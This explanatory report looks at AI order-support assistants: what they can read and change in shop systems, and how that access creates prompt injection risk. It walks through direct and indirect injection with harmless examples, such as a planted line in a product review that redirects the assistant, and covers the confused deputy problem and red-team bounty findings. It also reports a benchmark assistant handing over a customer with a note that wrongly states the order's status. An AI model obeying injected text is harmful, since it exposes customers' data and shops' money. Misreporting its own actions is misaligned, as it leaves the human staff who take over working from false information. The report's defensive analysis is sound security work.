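# AI assistants for online order support: what they can access and how that access creates prompt injection risk

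## What is an order-support assistant, and what is prompt injection?

An order-support assistant is a chat, email or voice system that handles customers' questions and requests about their orders. Many can look up a parcel, cancel an order, change a delivery address or start a refund. The assistant uses a large language model, a program that takes in text and predicts, piece by piece, what text should follow. Ordinary software carries messages between the customer and the model and connects the model to the shop's records. Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator, in this case the shop.

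Order support is distinctive because anyone who can open the shop's website can talk to the assistant, so the shop has to expect some users to be hostile. The assistant is also connected to systems that handle personal data and money.

### One request, step by step

The research benchmark *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) provides a public example of how such a system can be designed. It simulates an online shop to test how well language models handle customer service, and the shop's rules, tools and some sample records are public. The shop has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, all invented, and is deliberately simpler than a real one. The benchmark's scores for 2024 models are long out of date, but researchers still use the shop. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools, describes it with the same 15 tools. One of the invented customers, James Li of New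 York, has four orders. Suppose he opens the chat and types "where is my order?"

The application's code places his message after the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes system prompts as natural-language instructions that developers often put ahead of the model's other input. In the simulated shop, the system prompt is a couple of pages of plain English. The assistant must identify the customer, by email address or by name and postcode, before doing anything else. It may help only one customer per conversation, and it must list the details of any change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. The code also sends descriptions of the available tools, which are functions the model can call to fetch data from another system or change something in it.

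Many assistants add retrieval at about this point. Software searches a collection of documents, such as the shop's help pages, for passages relevant to the customer's message and pastes them into the model's input. The simulated shop has no such step, but *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sketches a furniture retailer's chatbot that has one. That chatbot uses retrieval for general questions, such as those about the return policy, and tools for specific lookups, such as the price of one sofa.

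For James Li, retrieval might turn up a page on usual delivery times, but that wouldn't tell him where his parcel is, and the model doesn't know either. Nette's *Tool Calling (Function Calling)*, a guide for web developers, explains that a model asked about an order it cannot look up will either admit it doesn't know or invent an answer that sounds as convincing as a true one.

So the model has to call a tool. OpenAI's *Function calling*, another developers' guide, sets out the cycle:

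1. The application sends the model the conversation and a list of tools.
2. The model replies with a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its inputs.
3. The application's code runs the function.
4. The code sends the result back to the model.
5. The model writes an answer, or asks for another call.

The model writes a request and code carries it out, so the model never accesses the order system directly. Microsoft's *Use the functions tool* describes the same split on Microsoft's platform.

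The cycle repeats several times for James Li. The model asks for his email address, as the system prompt requires, and then calls a tool that finds the matching customer number. Another call fetches his profile, which lists four orders, so the model asks which one he means. He says the one with the office chair, the model calls the order-lookup tool with that order's number, and the code returns the record. The record contains the status, "processed", and a tracking number, which are about all he wanted. It also contains his home address, the price of each item and the identifier of the gift card he paid with. All of this enters the model's input as text, so whether the reply leaves out the extra details depends on what the model writes.

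When a request falls outside what the assistant can do, the model has a tool that passes the customer to a human with a short summary. In one conversation that Yao and colleagues recorded, the assistant exchanged a keyboard for a customer, which changed the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested". It then tried to exchange a thermostat from the same order, but the code rejected the request because the shop allows exchanges only on delivered orders. The assistant handed the customer over with a note that wrongly gave the order's status as still "delivered". The human would have started work with false information, even though there had been no attack.

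### What the model decides and what code decides

Code controls what goes into the model's input, which tools are available and whether each tool call runs. The model chooses what to ask the customer, which tool to call and with what inputs, what to reply, and when to stop trying and hand the conversation to a human.

Code enforces some of the shop's rules, while others exist only as sentences in the system prompt. When the model calls the simulated shop's exchange tool, the code checks that the order exists and has the status "delivered", that the replacement is another version of the same product and in stock, and that the payment method belongs to the customer who placed the order. If any check fails, the call returns an error. But no code verifies that the customer said "yes". The exchange function also doesn't check that the order belongs to the person in the chat, because it takes an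 order number but has no input for who is asking. The rule against touching another customer's order therefore holds only as long as the model obeys it. This is a fair simplification in a benchmark that tests whether models obey rules, but it would be a serious defect in a live shop.

Developers can decide how much the model controls. OpenAI's guide advises them not to make the model fill in a value that the application already has. For example, if the customer has picked an order from a menu, the refund function should have no order number parameter, and code should supply the number instead. The guide recommends this to reduce the model's work, but it also improves security because the model can't pick the wrong order. Developers can also limit which tools the model may call at a given moment, or switch them all off.

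### Direct and indirect injection

Prompt injection targets the model. In direct injection, the person talking to the assistant types the hostile text. Suppose a shop's system prompt asks for dates in ordinary figures, and a customer adds to his delivery question a fake notice from the shop's management saying that dates now go in Roman numerals. If the assistant starts giving delivery dates in Roman numerals, the injection has worked, because the customer has overridden the shop's instruction, even though no one is harmed.

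In indirect injection, the hostile text is in content that the assistant reads. Suppose a customer's review of a garden chair includes a line asking any AI system that reads it to end every answer with a comment on the weather. Later, a different customer asks whether the chair comes with cushions. The assistant retrieves the review, answers the question and adds a comment on the weather. This customer typed nothing unusual and may never see the review. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, lists web pages, documents, emails and support tickets among the places where such text can be hidden.

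Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call both forms prompt injection, which is reasonable enough for someone designing a defence around the model. For a shop, the distinction still seems worth keeping because it bears on who the attacker is and who gets hurt. Their own comparison cases show this. An assistant that manages one person's email has the same access as that person, who gains nothing by attacking it, so the threat comes from outsiders who send messages. A shop's assistant may have access that the person in the chat lacks, which gives that person a motive to attack it. They also describe a case in between, in which an attacker tricks an honest customer into pasting a hostile message into the chat, so the route is direct but the customer is the victim.

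### Why it is possible

The model writes its reply to James Li from a single stream of text that contains the system prompt, the tool descriptions, perhaps a help page, his messages and the order record. David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that current models enforce no security boundary inside that stream. He contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. Developers can prevent that attack by fixing the command in advance, so that the database treats whatever the visitor types only as a value. A language model has no equivalent setting, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully solve the problem.

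Developers use tags to mark which parts of the stream come from the operator, the user or a tool. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) tested how far models rely on these tags. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognise the tag. Because the passages were the same under every tag, the probes could learn only the tag's effect. The researchers found that a text's tags and style feed into much the same internal features, and that style has the stronger effect when the two conflict. The model can therefore internally represent text that reads like an operator's instruction as one, even when its tag marks it as something else. This is one paper's account of the mechanism, but it would explain why labelling alone has not solved prompt injection.

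### Two things people confuse with it

An assistant that tells a customer about a 90-day return window the shop has never offered has made a mistake, possibly an expensive one, but this is prompt injection only if someone planted the false claim. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) counts wrong information and broken policies among the ordinary failures that occur in customer-service work without an attacker. OWASP (2026), a non-profit that publishes a ranked list of security risks in language-model applications, also treats the two separately. Its list ranks prompt injection first and misinformation, which includes information the model makes up, seventh, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

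If OWASP ranked risks by recorded incidents alone, though, prompt injection would not make its top ten, while misinformation would be among the leading risks. OWASP attributes this to companies working hard to prevent injection, so that fewer clean cases reach public databases. That may be true, but there would also be few recorded cases if attacks were simply rare.

Jailbreaks are harder to separate from prompt injection. A jailbreak is an attempt to get past restrictions on what a model will say, and Simon Willison (2024), a software developer who writes often about these attacks, complained that people kept calling this "prompt injection". The categories overlap, since NIST notes that an attacker can inject a jailbreak to override a system prompt. For a shop, a practical test is whether anything happened beyond the text on the screen. For example, a customer who gets the furniture chatbot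 to insult its own sofas has not obtained anyone's address or a refund.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues nonetheless conclude that keeping the chatbot on topic is the largest problem in their furniture case. This ranking depends on two stated assumptions: the retrieved documents are internal and exclude product reviews, and proper authentication prevents customers from accessing other people's orders. If either assumption is false for a shop's assistant, the shop faces more serious risks than screenshots of off-topic replies.

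### Read permission, write permission and least privilege

Those worries depend on what the assistant can retrieve (read permission) and what it can change (write permission). In the simulated shop, looking up an order takes read permission and changing its delivery address takes write permission. Six of the shop's tools read, seven write, one does arithmetic, and one calls a human. Read permission also carries risk, because whatever a tool returns enters the model's input and can end up in a reply.

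Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs. To answer James Li's question, the assistant needed the status and tracking number of his order, and it needed no write permission. It also received his address and payment details, and throughout the exchange it could change the shop's records in seven ways.

To assess the risk, David C suggests assuming that a successful injection lets the attacker do anything they could do with direct access to the assistant's tools. Checks in code still hold under that assumption. An attacker controlling the simulated shop's assistant could not exchange an undelivered order, because the exchange function would reject it, but could exchange a delivered one without the owner's consent, because the consent requirement appears only in the system prompt.

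## What can these assistants read and change?

Commercial products give an order-support assistant most of the access that the simulated shop's 15 tools provide. Several also let it send a free replacement parcel, issue a gift card or create a discount code. Each shop chooses which of these abilities to switch on, so two shops with the same product may run very different assistants.

Much of the public documentation concerns Shopify, a platform that hosts online shops and stores their orders, customer records and stock levels. An outside app, such as a helpdesk with a built-in AI assistant, reaches those records through Shopify's programming interface. According to Shopify's guide to access scopes, the developer declares which named permissions (scopes) the app needs, such as `read_orders`, and the shop approves them when it installs the app.

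### What they read

One of the fullest inventories is Sher's *Use Data connector templates*, which lists the ready-made connections between various shop systems and Fin, an assistant from the customer-service company Intercom. Through the Shopify connections, Fin can fetch a customer's profile and orders, including each order's status, items, shipping address and tracking. It can also look up payment attempts (to explain why one failed), refunds, and a timeline of up to 50 events per order.

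Fin can read a gift card's last four characters, balance and expiry date, but never the full code. A shop that takes payments through Stripe, a payment company, can also let Fin look up the customer's record there. In Intercom's example, that record has 22 fields, including the customer's address and account balance, and the shop selects which ones Fin can read. The simulated shop has no step for selecting fields, so James Li's whole order record entered the model's input.

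Fin can look up a Shopify order only if it belongs to the verified customer or to an email address that the customer has verified with a one-time code. However, Sher mentions that when a shop reserves a discount code for one person, the summary Fin receives from Shopify includes that person's name. A shopper who asks whether such a code still works could therefore bring another customer's name into the model's input without attempting an attack.

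Sher's Shopify list doesn't include loyalty points, but an assistant may still be able to read them, because some products let a shop build its own connections. *Create an action for AI Agent*, a guide by the maker of the Gorgias helpdesk for online shops, describes an editor that can send web requests to any third-party service. If a shop keeps its points in a separate loyalty app, an assistant could fetch the balance with such a request.

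Past conversations are stored in the helpdesk, where permissions can be very broad. As of October 2025, according to Gorgias' *OAuth2 Scopes*, an outside app could request only one scope for access to a shop's helpdesk data, `write:all`. This scope let the app read and change everything the authorising user could access, presumably including old tickets if that user was a support worker. Gorgias said it planned to add narrower scopes.

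### What they change

Gorgias' *AI Agent Actions* describes what the company's assistant, AI Agent, can do to a Shopify order. When a shopper asks to cancel, AI Agent checks that the order is unfulfilled (not yet dispatched). It then cancels the order, restocks the goods and sends a confirmation email, and the shopper gets a full refund. A shop that lets AI Agent cancel orders therefore also lets it issue refunds, even if the shop has never turned on a separate refund permission.

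Gorgias documents five other changes:

- **Edit the shipping address.** AI Agent checks that the order is unfulfilled and asks the shopper to confirm the new address.
- **Remove an item.** The shopper confirms the change and gets a refund for that item.
- **Replace an item.** AI Agent can swap one item for another. It refunds the difference if the new item is cheaper, and passes the request to a human if the shopper owes more.
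- **Reship an order for free.** AI Agent duplicates an order that got lost or arrived damaged, and the shopper pays nothing.
- **Add a note to the order.** The shop writes the note's text in advance, for example to record that AI Agent changed the address.

Free reshipment seems to have the loosest conditions of these. AI Agent decides whether a parcel is lost by interpreting the shipping information and judging whether the order has been in transit too long. For a damaged parcel, the only trigger Gorgias describes is the shopper's report of damage.

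It is also unclear whether code enforces the fulfilment check or the model is just supposed to follow it, because Gorgias writes only that AI Agent "checks" the order's status. Its guide to creating actions describes separate, optional conditions that a shop can attach, such as a minimum order total for a discount. The guide also gives the example of a condition that blocks address edits once an order has shipped, which suggests that such a check may not always be in place.

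Assistants also differ in when they ask the customer to confirm an action. Gorgias turns confirmation on automatically for irreversible actions, such as cancelling an order, but a shop can turn it off after acknowledging that the action will then run without asking. Most of the Intercom connections that change something include an instruction for Fin to explain the change and wait for a yes. The Shopify connections for cancelling an order, updating an order and creating a refund lack that instruction, and Sher tells shops to add it themselves. One place to add it is the connection's written description, but a rule there has the same weakness as the consent rule in the simulated shop.

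Fin has many other write permissions. On Shopify it can change an order's note, tags, email address or shipping address, refund items or postage, issue or disable a gift card, create a one-time discount code, and subscribe the customer to marketing messages. Through one of its Stripe connections, it can retry the charge on an unpaid invoice when a customer has just updated their card. On BigCommerce, another platform for online shops, the shop sets the value of coupons and gift certificates in advance and Fin can't change it. This is consistent with OpenAI's advice not to have the model supply values that are already known.

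Neither Gorgias nor Intercom includes sending a return label in its Shopify list. But Shopify's `write_returns` scope lets an app create and process returns, so a shop or developer could build the feature.

A cancellation or address change can go wrong even without an attacker. Gorgias warns that its AI Agent makes these changes only in Shopify and doesn't pass them to outside warehouse or delivery systems. If a warehouse already has the order, it might ship the goods after the customer has been refunded, or send them to the old address. Gorgias suggests a time limit, such as two hours, for changes, and it offers separate actions for cancelling orders in some warehouse systems.

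Larger companies often use general customer-service platforms. Zendesk offers three Shopify actions for automated workflows: search for an order, cancel an order (with an optional refund) and refund an order in full. A model doesn't necessarily run these actions unsupervised. A separate Zendesk feature, auto assist, only suggests lookups, cancellations and refunds to a human support worker. Ozil (2025), in *Secure Service Agents with Customer Verification*, explains that data in Salesforce's service agents is safe by default and that developers or administrators open access by granting permissions. He advises particular care on sites where visitors don't sign in. One Salesforce AppExchange add-on lets an agent cancel an item in an order using an item number that a guest order lookup can supply.

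### Connections through MCP

Some shops connect an assistant through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common standard that lets an AI application discover and call another system's tools. The program that offers the tools is called an MCP server. Three MCP servers for Shopify orders differ greatly in what they let an assistant do.

The broadest is the *Shopify Orders and Fulfillment MCP server* from Workato, which makes software for connecting business systems. Its six tools let the model fetch an order by number, search orders by customer email, status, date or tag, and list unshipped orders. The model can also mark an order as shipped, add an internal staff note, and cancel an unfulfilled order with a refund. The model writes the note itself, whereas the note in Gorgias' action has fixed text. One of Workato's example prompts is "What orders need to ship today?", which seems more likely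 to come from staff than from a shopper. The server may suit staff, but a shop that used it for public chat would let the model search other people's orders.

Shopify's *Customer Accounts MCP server* lets customers check orders and manage account details through an assistant. The customer must first sign in through OAuth, a standard way to authorise an app without giving it your password. If the assistant requests customer data before then, the server returns an error and the app has to start the sign-in. The developer must also request access to the customer's name, email address, phone number and postal address, and give a reason for each.

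Shopify's *Order MCP* is the narrowest. It implements the 8 April 2026 version of a shared protocol for AI shopping agents. Its single tool fetches one order and changes nothing. The server returns only orders that the buyer placed through the same agent, so the agent can't retrieve orders placed directly on the shop's website or the buyer's history elsewhere. The result is still fairly detailed, with the items and prices, the recipient's name and street address, the tracking number, and any refunds or returns. It also includes a link to the shop's order page, where the customer can find out about a refund or return.

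But that restriction applies to the agent, not to the person talking to it. If one shopping agent has placed orders for a thousand buyers, its token covers all of those orders, and the agent's developer has to make sure each buyer sees only their own.

The table compares six of these products. Gorgias, Intercom, Workato and Zendesk change their products often and put no fixed dates on the relevant help pages, so a shop should check an entry before relying on it.

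| Product | What it reads | What it changes | Conditions | Credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorgias' AI Agent | Customer profile, orders, product availability | Cancels with a full refund; edits the address; removes, replaces or reships items; adds notes | Order unfulfilled for cancellations, address edits and removals; extra conditions optional; confirmation on by default for irreversible actions | The shop's Shopify connection, which staff also use |
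| Intercom's Fin, as Sher describes it | Profile, orders, payments, refunds, gift card balances | Cancels, refunds and edits orders; issues gift cards and discount codes; changes marketing consent | Order lookups limited to the verified customer; no confirmation step for cancelling, updating or refunding until the shop adds one | The shop's existing Shopify integration |
| Zendesk's Shopify actions | Orders, by email address, order ID or date | Cancels with an optional refund; refunds in full | The shop builds them into its workflow | The account of the user who connected Shopify |
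| Workato's server | Orders, by number or by search, including by customer email | Cancels with an optional refund; marks orders as shipped; writes staff notes | Cancellation only before fulfilment and with a reason | The connecting user's own login, or a connection that the builder set up |
| Shopify's Customer Accounts server | The signed-in customer's orders and account details | Account preferences | Customer signs in; developer justifies each personal field | A token from the customer's OAuth sign-in |
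| Shopify's Order server | One order at a time, with address, tracking and refunds | Nothing | Only orders placed through the same agent | The agent's own token, valid for 60 minutes |

### What the connection allows and what one conversation needs

The assistant needed two pieces of information about one order to tell James Li where his office chair was. Commercial assistants usually have far wider permissions than this task requires.

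The Shopify App Store listing for *Gorgias* is the clearest public record, showing what the app can access in any shop that installs it. In September 2026 the list included customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers, postal addresses, locations, IP addresses and browsers. Gorgias could also edit customer records, draft orders, existing orders, discounts and the shop's website, including its theme (the files that control how the site looks). A slightly later version of the listing adds returns.

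Much of this access has an ordinary explanation. Gorgias explains that human support staff, who routinely look up customers and issue refunds, use the same Shopify connection as AI Agent. The website permissions are probably there so that Gorgias can install its chat window. Still, the assistant's connection has all the access the whole helpdesk needs, and that access can expand. When Gorgias adds a feature that needs more data, it asks the shop to update the app's permissions, and a Shopify administrator has to sign in and approve the change.

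A support tool can have access to more order history than a customer's question requires. A question about a missing parcel normally concerns one order, and Gorgias's helpdesk shows support staff only the 10 most recent orders beside a ticket, but Gorgias has access to all order history. By default, Shopify's order scopes cover only orders from the last 60 days, and an app needs a further scope, `read_all_orders`, for older ones. Despite its name, this scope also extends write permission to older orders if the app already has write permission on recent ones.

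Workato's server allows a more exact comparison because its tools and default scopes are both public. By default, it requests ten scopes for reading and writing customers, stock, products, orders and draft orders. Answering "Where is my order?" requires only `read_orders`. None of the six tools edits a product description or a customer's record, so the server seems to request some write permissions that its tools never use. The person setting up the connection can choose different scopes.

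The model can call only the tools that the application offers it, even if the application's connection to the shop allows more. None of Gorgias' ready-made order actions involves the shop's theme, so an attacker who took control of AI Agent through the chat could not redesign the website unless the shop had built an action that did so. The list of permissions in the App Store is therefore an upper limit on what the assistant could be set up to do, not a list of what an injection can achieve today.

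The surplus access matters mainly because it removes a step at which someone might reconsider giving the assistant more abilities. Once a shop has connected Shopify to Gorgias, AI Agent "already has permission to access customer data" and needs no further approval from Shopify to start cancelling orders. A support manager can add that ability in a few clicks. An attacker who stole the credential itself would also get all the access the connection allows, without going through the model.

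Developers can't limit a shop-wide connection to one customer's data. Under Shopify's guide, developers should request only the data their app needs, but the narrowest shop-wide scope that would let an assistant answer James Li, `read_orders`, covers every customer's orders from the last 60 days. Something other than the scope has to select his orders. Shopify's customer scopes, which the Customer Accounts server uses, are for data that belongs to one customer, so they come much closer to the access needed for a single conversation.

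### Limits from outside the shop

Shopify's *Work with protected customer data* requires apps that handle customer data to process only the minimum personal data they need to work, and to tell shops what they process and why. Level 1 protected data is customer data without names, addresses, phone numbers or email addresses, and level 2 includes them. Apps with level 2 data must meet extra requirements, such as logging access to the data and having a plan to prevent leaks.

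Shopify enforces some of its limits on customer data in code. If it has approved an app for names and email addresses only, it blanks out the phone number and address before returning a record. According to Shopify's *Protected customer data access required to use the Customer Account API*, apps have had to meet at least the level 1 requirements for protected customer data to use that API since 26 August 2024.

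However, the review applies to public apps, which any shop can install. Custom apps, which a developer builds for a particular shop, get both levels without review in most cases. An in-house assistant may therefore face less outside scrutiny than a commercial one, even though its builders may have less experience securing it. Shopify also judges the minimum against what the whole app does, so a helpdesk that shows staff a full customer profile can justify access to that profile even if its assistant mostly reports tracking numbers.

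Similarly, Article 5(1)(c) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, Regulation 2016/679) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. The UK has kept this wording, and its data protection regulator, the ICO, tells organisations to identify the minimum personal data they need and hold no more than that. They must also be able to show that they have processes to ensure this.

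How far this limits an assistant depends on how broadly the shop defines the purpose. If the purpose is "customer service", the shop can defend giving the model the whole order record, because some customers will ask about the address or the payment. The home address is hard to justify if the purpose is to answer one question about a parcel. *Principles of Data Protection*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, says that purposes should be specific and explicit, which favours the narrower definition. But the principle doesn't name any fields, so each shop has to make and defend its own list.

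Card data has more concrete rules. The PCI Security Standards Council sets security standards for the card industry. Its main standard, PCI DSS, forbids shops to keep a card's security code after the bank has authorised the payment, and normally limits the card number that staff see to the digits identifying the issuer and the last four. In September 2025, the Council also published principles for AI in payment systems, including AI agents that act on their own, but these are high-level points for companies to consider. Shopify requires apps to get its specific approval before they can read customers' saved payment methods.

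These rules reduce what an assistant can reveal about a card, but they do little to limit refunds, because a refund doesn't require the card number. Zendesk's refund action takes an order ID, notes and an option to notify the customer. Workato's cancellation tool can send the money back to the original payment method without identifying the card to the model.

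## Whose authority does the assistant act with, and how does it know the customer?

When the assistant's software requests an order record, the order system checks the credential sent with the request, then returns the record or refuses. It has no access to the chat itself. A service credential identifies the assistant's software and usually gives access to every customer's orders, as Shopify's shop-wide `read_orders` scope does. A customer-bound credential is issued when a customer signs in and gives access only to that customer's records.

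Salesforce's developer guide *Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions* describes a similar split. When an employee asks an internal assistant for something, the action runs with that employee's identity. When a shopper asks a "service agent", Salesforce's term for an assistant that faces customers, the action runs with the agent's own identity, so developers have to take extra care that the shopper is entitled to the data. This is presumably because employees have Salesforce accounts with permissions attached and most shoppers don't, but it means that strangers on the internet reach the shop's records with the agent's authority.

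### One request for a stranger's order

Suppose a stranger opens the chat, gives the number of James Li's office-chair order and asks where the parcel is going. In a shop that relies on a service credential alone, this happens:

1. The application sends the stranger's message to the model, along with the tool descriptions.
2. The model writes a call to the order-lookup tool and fills in James Li's order number.
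3. The application's code attaches the service credential and sends the request to the order system.
4. The order system confirms that the credential is valid and covers orders, and returns the record.
5. The record, which includes James Li's home address, enters the model's input, and the model writes a reply.

At step 4 the order system receives the same request it would have received if James Li had asked. Only the model can prevent the disclosure of his address, either by requiring identification before step 2 or by leaving the address out of the reply at step 5. A model that follows its system prompt will refuse. If an injection gets the model to ignore the prompt, nothing else protects the address. The simulated shop works this way.

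Shopify's Customer Accounts server handles the same request differently. It answers only for signed-in customers, so the assistant's app first sends the stranger's browser to the shop's sign-in page. Without James Li's login, the stranger can only sign in with their own. The app then receives a short-lived code, exchanges it for an access token and requests the order with the token attached. James Li's order isn't among the stranger's orders, so the server should reply that it can't find it. Shopify lists "order not found" among the server's standard errors. An injection could make the model request James Li's order repeatedly, but the result would be the same.

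The protection depends on the app attaching the right token. An app that serves many customers holds many tokens, and if its code mixes up two conversations, the server will return the wrong person's orders without an error. The token also has to stop working when the customer withdraws access. Beede tested two workplace assistants for a month in *Confused Deputies in Slack* and found that access to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, continued after the user had explicitly disconnected it.

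A customer-bound credential also gives James Li little protection when he is the one in the chat. If the assistant reads a hostile product review during his signed-in session, any tool call that results carries his token, and the server accepts it as his. The attacker can then reach only his records, which is still a large improvement on reaching every customer's.

### The confused deputy

An assistant that opens James Li's order for a stranger is a confused deputy, a program that misuses its authority because someone with less authority induced it to. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

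Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can execute. A customer could also name a file in which the compiler would put debugging notes. Tymshare wanted statistics on how people used the compiler, so it gave the compiler permission to write files in its own directory, which held both the statistics file and Tymshare's billing file. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging notes. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing file.

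Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and Tymshare, with no way to indicate which it was using for a given file. An assistant with a service credential is in much the same position. The stranger supplies a name (the order number), the shop supplies the authority (the credential), and the order system can't detect that they came from different parties.

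His account of when the compiler became unsafe also applies to shops. The code for writing debugging notes was correct at first and became wrong when someone gave the compiler the extra permission. Similarly, an order-search tool can be safe while only staff use it, then leak order data once the shop connects it to public chat, even though nobody has changed its code.

Hardy considered having the compiler check for forbidden file names, but then someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to specify whose authority it was using, but this soon proved awkward because some programs needed more than two authorities. Hardy favoured the capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and grants permission to use it. The customer would hand over a capability for their own output file, and the compiler would write only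 to that file. A customer-bound token is only partly like a capability, because it carries the customer's permission but the model still has to name the order.

The analogy is weaker for the deputy itself. Hardy's compiler always did what its code specified. The customer could give it a misleading file name but could not change its task, so fixing the permissions fixed the problem. A language model takes its instructions from text, some of which an attacker can write, which is why David C calls models "inherently confusable". The compiler took its file name from the customer who ran it, but even someone who never uses the assistant, such as a product reviewer, can confuse it.

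Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an article from a security software company, recommends capabilities for AI agents. This doesn't really conflict with David C's view, because capabilities would limit what a confused model could do without making it any harder to confuse. He makes a similar recommendation, borrowed from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. If the text came from a visitor who hasn't signed in, the model could access little beyond the shop's public information.

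There is some evidence of the problem in working systems. Beede's two assistants acted with over-privileged service accounts instead of the permissions of the employee who asked. They served a company's staff, so the result doesn't show how often shops make the same mistake, but the company at least knew who those users were.

### The check in code

A shop can keep a service credential and still refuse the stranger if it adds an object-level authorisation check. This is code that tests, for every request, whether this requester may access this particular order. Salesforce gives a worked example for a shopping application:

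1. A verification step confirms who the customer is, and code stores that customer's ID in a variable that the user does not control.
2. The order-lookup action takes the customer ID from the variable and the order number from the conversation.
3. If the ID is missing or matches no customer record, the action returns an error.
4. Otherwise the action retrieves the orders that belong to that customer, and returns the one with the requested number.

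If the stranger verifies their own identity and then gives James Li's order number, step 4 searches the stranger's orders and finds nothing. The agent's authority may well extend to James Li's order, but the action never returns it. The model can safely pass on the order number here because the number doesn't determine whose orders are searched, so a wrong one can at worst select another of the same customer's orders.

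The same technique works for changes. Ozil describes a booking action where code fills in the verified customer's contact ID, so the agent can't make a booking in anyone else's name. A cancellation or refund tool could get its customer ID the same way.

Web developers had this problem long before language models. *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization* describes how attackers replace their own record's identifier in a web request with someone else's, and the server returns the data without checking permissions. It advises developers to use identifiers stored in the session rather than rely on those the client sends. For an order-support assistant, any value the model fills in should count as coming from the client, because the model may have copied it from a stranger's message.

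The page also recommends random identifiers that nobody can guess. These would help, but order numbers make poor secrets because they appear in emails and paperwork and are often short. One Shopify chatbot gives its users #1001 as an example order number.

An identifier can also be wrong without an attack. Intercom warns shops that a bad actor may give Fin a value belonging to someone else's account, and that Fin may also hallucinate a value and retrieve the wrong customer's data. It considers the chance of a hallucination low but not zero. For both cases, it advises that the server holding the data check that the user has access to it. This seems the best argument for the check, since it works whether the wrong value came from an attack or a model error. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* likewise tells developers to put authorisation in the downstream systems rather than let the model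 decide what is allowed.

But a check is reliable only if the customer ID it uses is reliable. Some shops store a customer's Shopify ID as an attribute in their Intercom profile. Intercom points out that if customers can edit this attribute, one of them can replace their own ID with a victim's. The lookup code will then work correctly and return the victim's data. Intercom recommends a setting that blocks customers from updating such attributes through its chat widget.

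The check also has to cover every tool. In a Salesforce training exercise, the agent asks for a one-time code before discussing a support case but then cancels an order without any check, because the trainee has added authentication to only one of the two topics. Salesforce included this gap deliberately, and notes that cancelling an order should always require authentication. A shop that adds abilities one at a time could easily leave the same gap by accident.

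### How the customer proves who they are

Even a perfect object-level check will let a stranger see James Li's orders if the shop has mistaken the stranger for James Li. Shops identify customers in several ways, which prove quite different things.

A **signed-in session** shows that the person is using a browser in which someone logged in to the customer's account. With Intercom's chat widget, the shop can pass on the customer's identity in a JSON web token, a signed piece of data that a visitor can't alter without invalidating the signature. Code checks the token without involving the model. This check can't detect a stolen password or a borrowed laptop, and it covers only the widget. For email and other channels, Intercom tells shops to use a one-time code or another secure method before revealing any customer data.

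**An order number plus an email address** shows that the person knows two facts that anyone who has seen the order confirmation would also know. Shipped Suite's *How does AI verifies customer identity*, a help page for a retail assistant, describes a sensible limit: a customer who passes this check can discuss that one order but can't access the rest of the account. If the email address doesn't match, the assistant asks for the postcode or whether the order is under another address. In a marketing example from Salesforce, the shopper gives only an email address, and the agent finds the order and says when it shipped. An email address alone proves almost nothing about who the shopper is, though the example may leave out steps.

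Code can compare these details with the order record, but the result must also limit later tool calls to the identified customer. In the simulated shop, a tool identifies the customer in code, but the limit on later calls exists only as an instruction in the system prompt.

A one-time code sent by email shows that the person can read the customer's mailbox at that moment. Sher's *Secure Data connectors with One-Time Passcode* gives this as the code's purpose. ServiceNow's *Email One-time passwords (OTP) authentication* describes a process for voice assistants in which the platform generates the code, validates it and takes the email address from a stored record. All of this should happen outside the model. If the model checked the code, an injection could make it accept a wrong one, and if the address came from the conversation, an attacker could have the code sent to their own mailbox. For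 some uses, ServiceNow recommends adding a stronger factor, such as a notification that the customer approves on their phone.

The point at which the assistant asks for the code also matters. *Shoply AI Can Now Cancel Orders* (Jiang, 2026) describes a Shopify chatbot that takes an email address and order number, looks up the order, and confirms the product, the order date and whether it has shipped. The chatbot sends a six-digit code only after confirming these details, and the customer must provide the code before it cancels anything. The code protects the cancellation, but anyone with the email address and order number can apparently see the order details without it. A shop might reasonably accept that for socks but not for medical supplies.

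Shipped Suite's assistant treats customers who write by email or text message as "automatically authenticated" by their address or phone number. But an email's sender can put any address in the visible sender line. The address is useful evidence only if the mail system has verified it and the assistant uses that verified address.

**Caller ID** shows which number a call appears to come from. ElevenLabs, which sells voice assistants, warns that callers can fake the number or share a phone, and recommends combining caller ID with a second factor. It also says that a tool must check who is calling, because the model should not infer this from the conversation.

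### What De Ceukelaire found in live assistants

Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug bounty company Intigriti, spent a few weekends looking for flaws in customer-service assistants by testing how they handled chat messages, emails and phone calls. He presented the results in August 2026 at DEF CON 34, a hacker conference. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) reports that the work involved no automated scanners and earned more than $50,000 in bounties, which bug bounty programmes pay to outsiders who report security flaws.

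The payments suggest that companies accepted at least some of the flaws as real. However, Intigriti's account leaves most targets unnamed, gives no figure for how many assistants resisted, and doesn't separate the bounties for identity flaws from the rest. It is good evidence that these failures exist in live systems, but not of how common they are. It also can't show whether criminals exploit them. Incidents such as the Meta account takeovers are better evidence of that.

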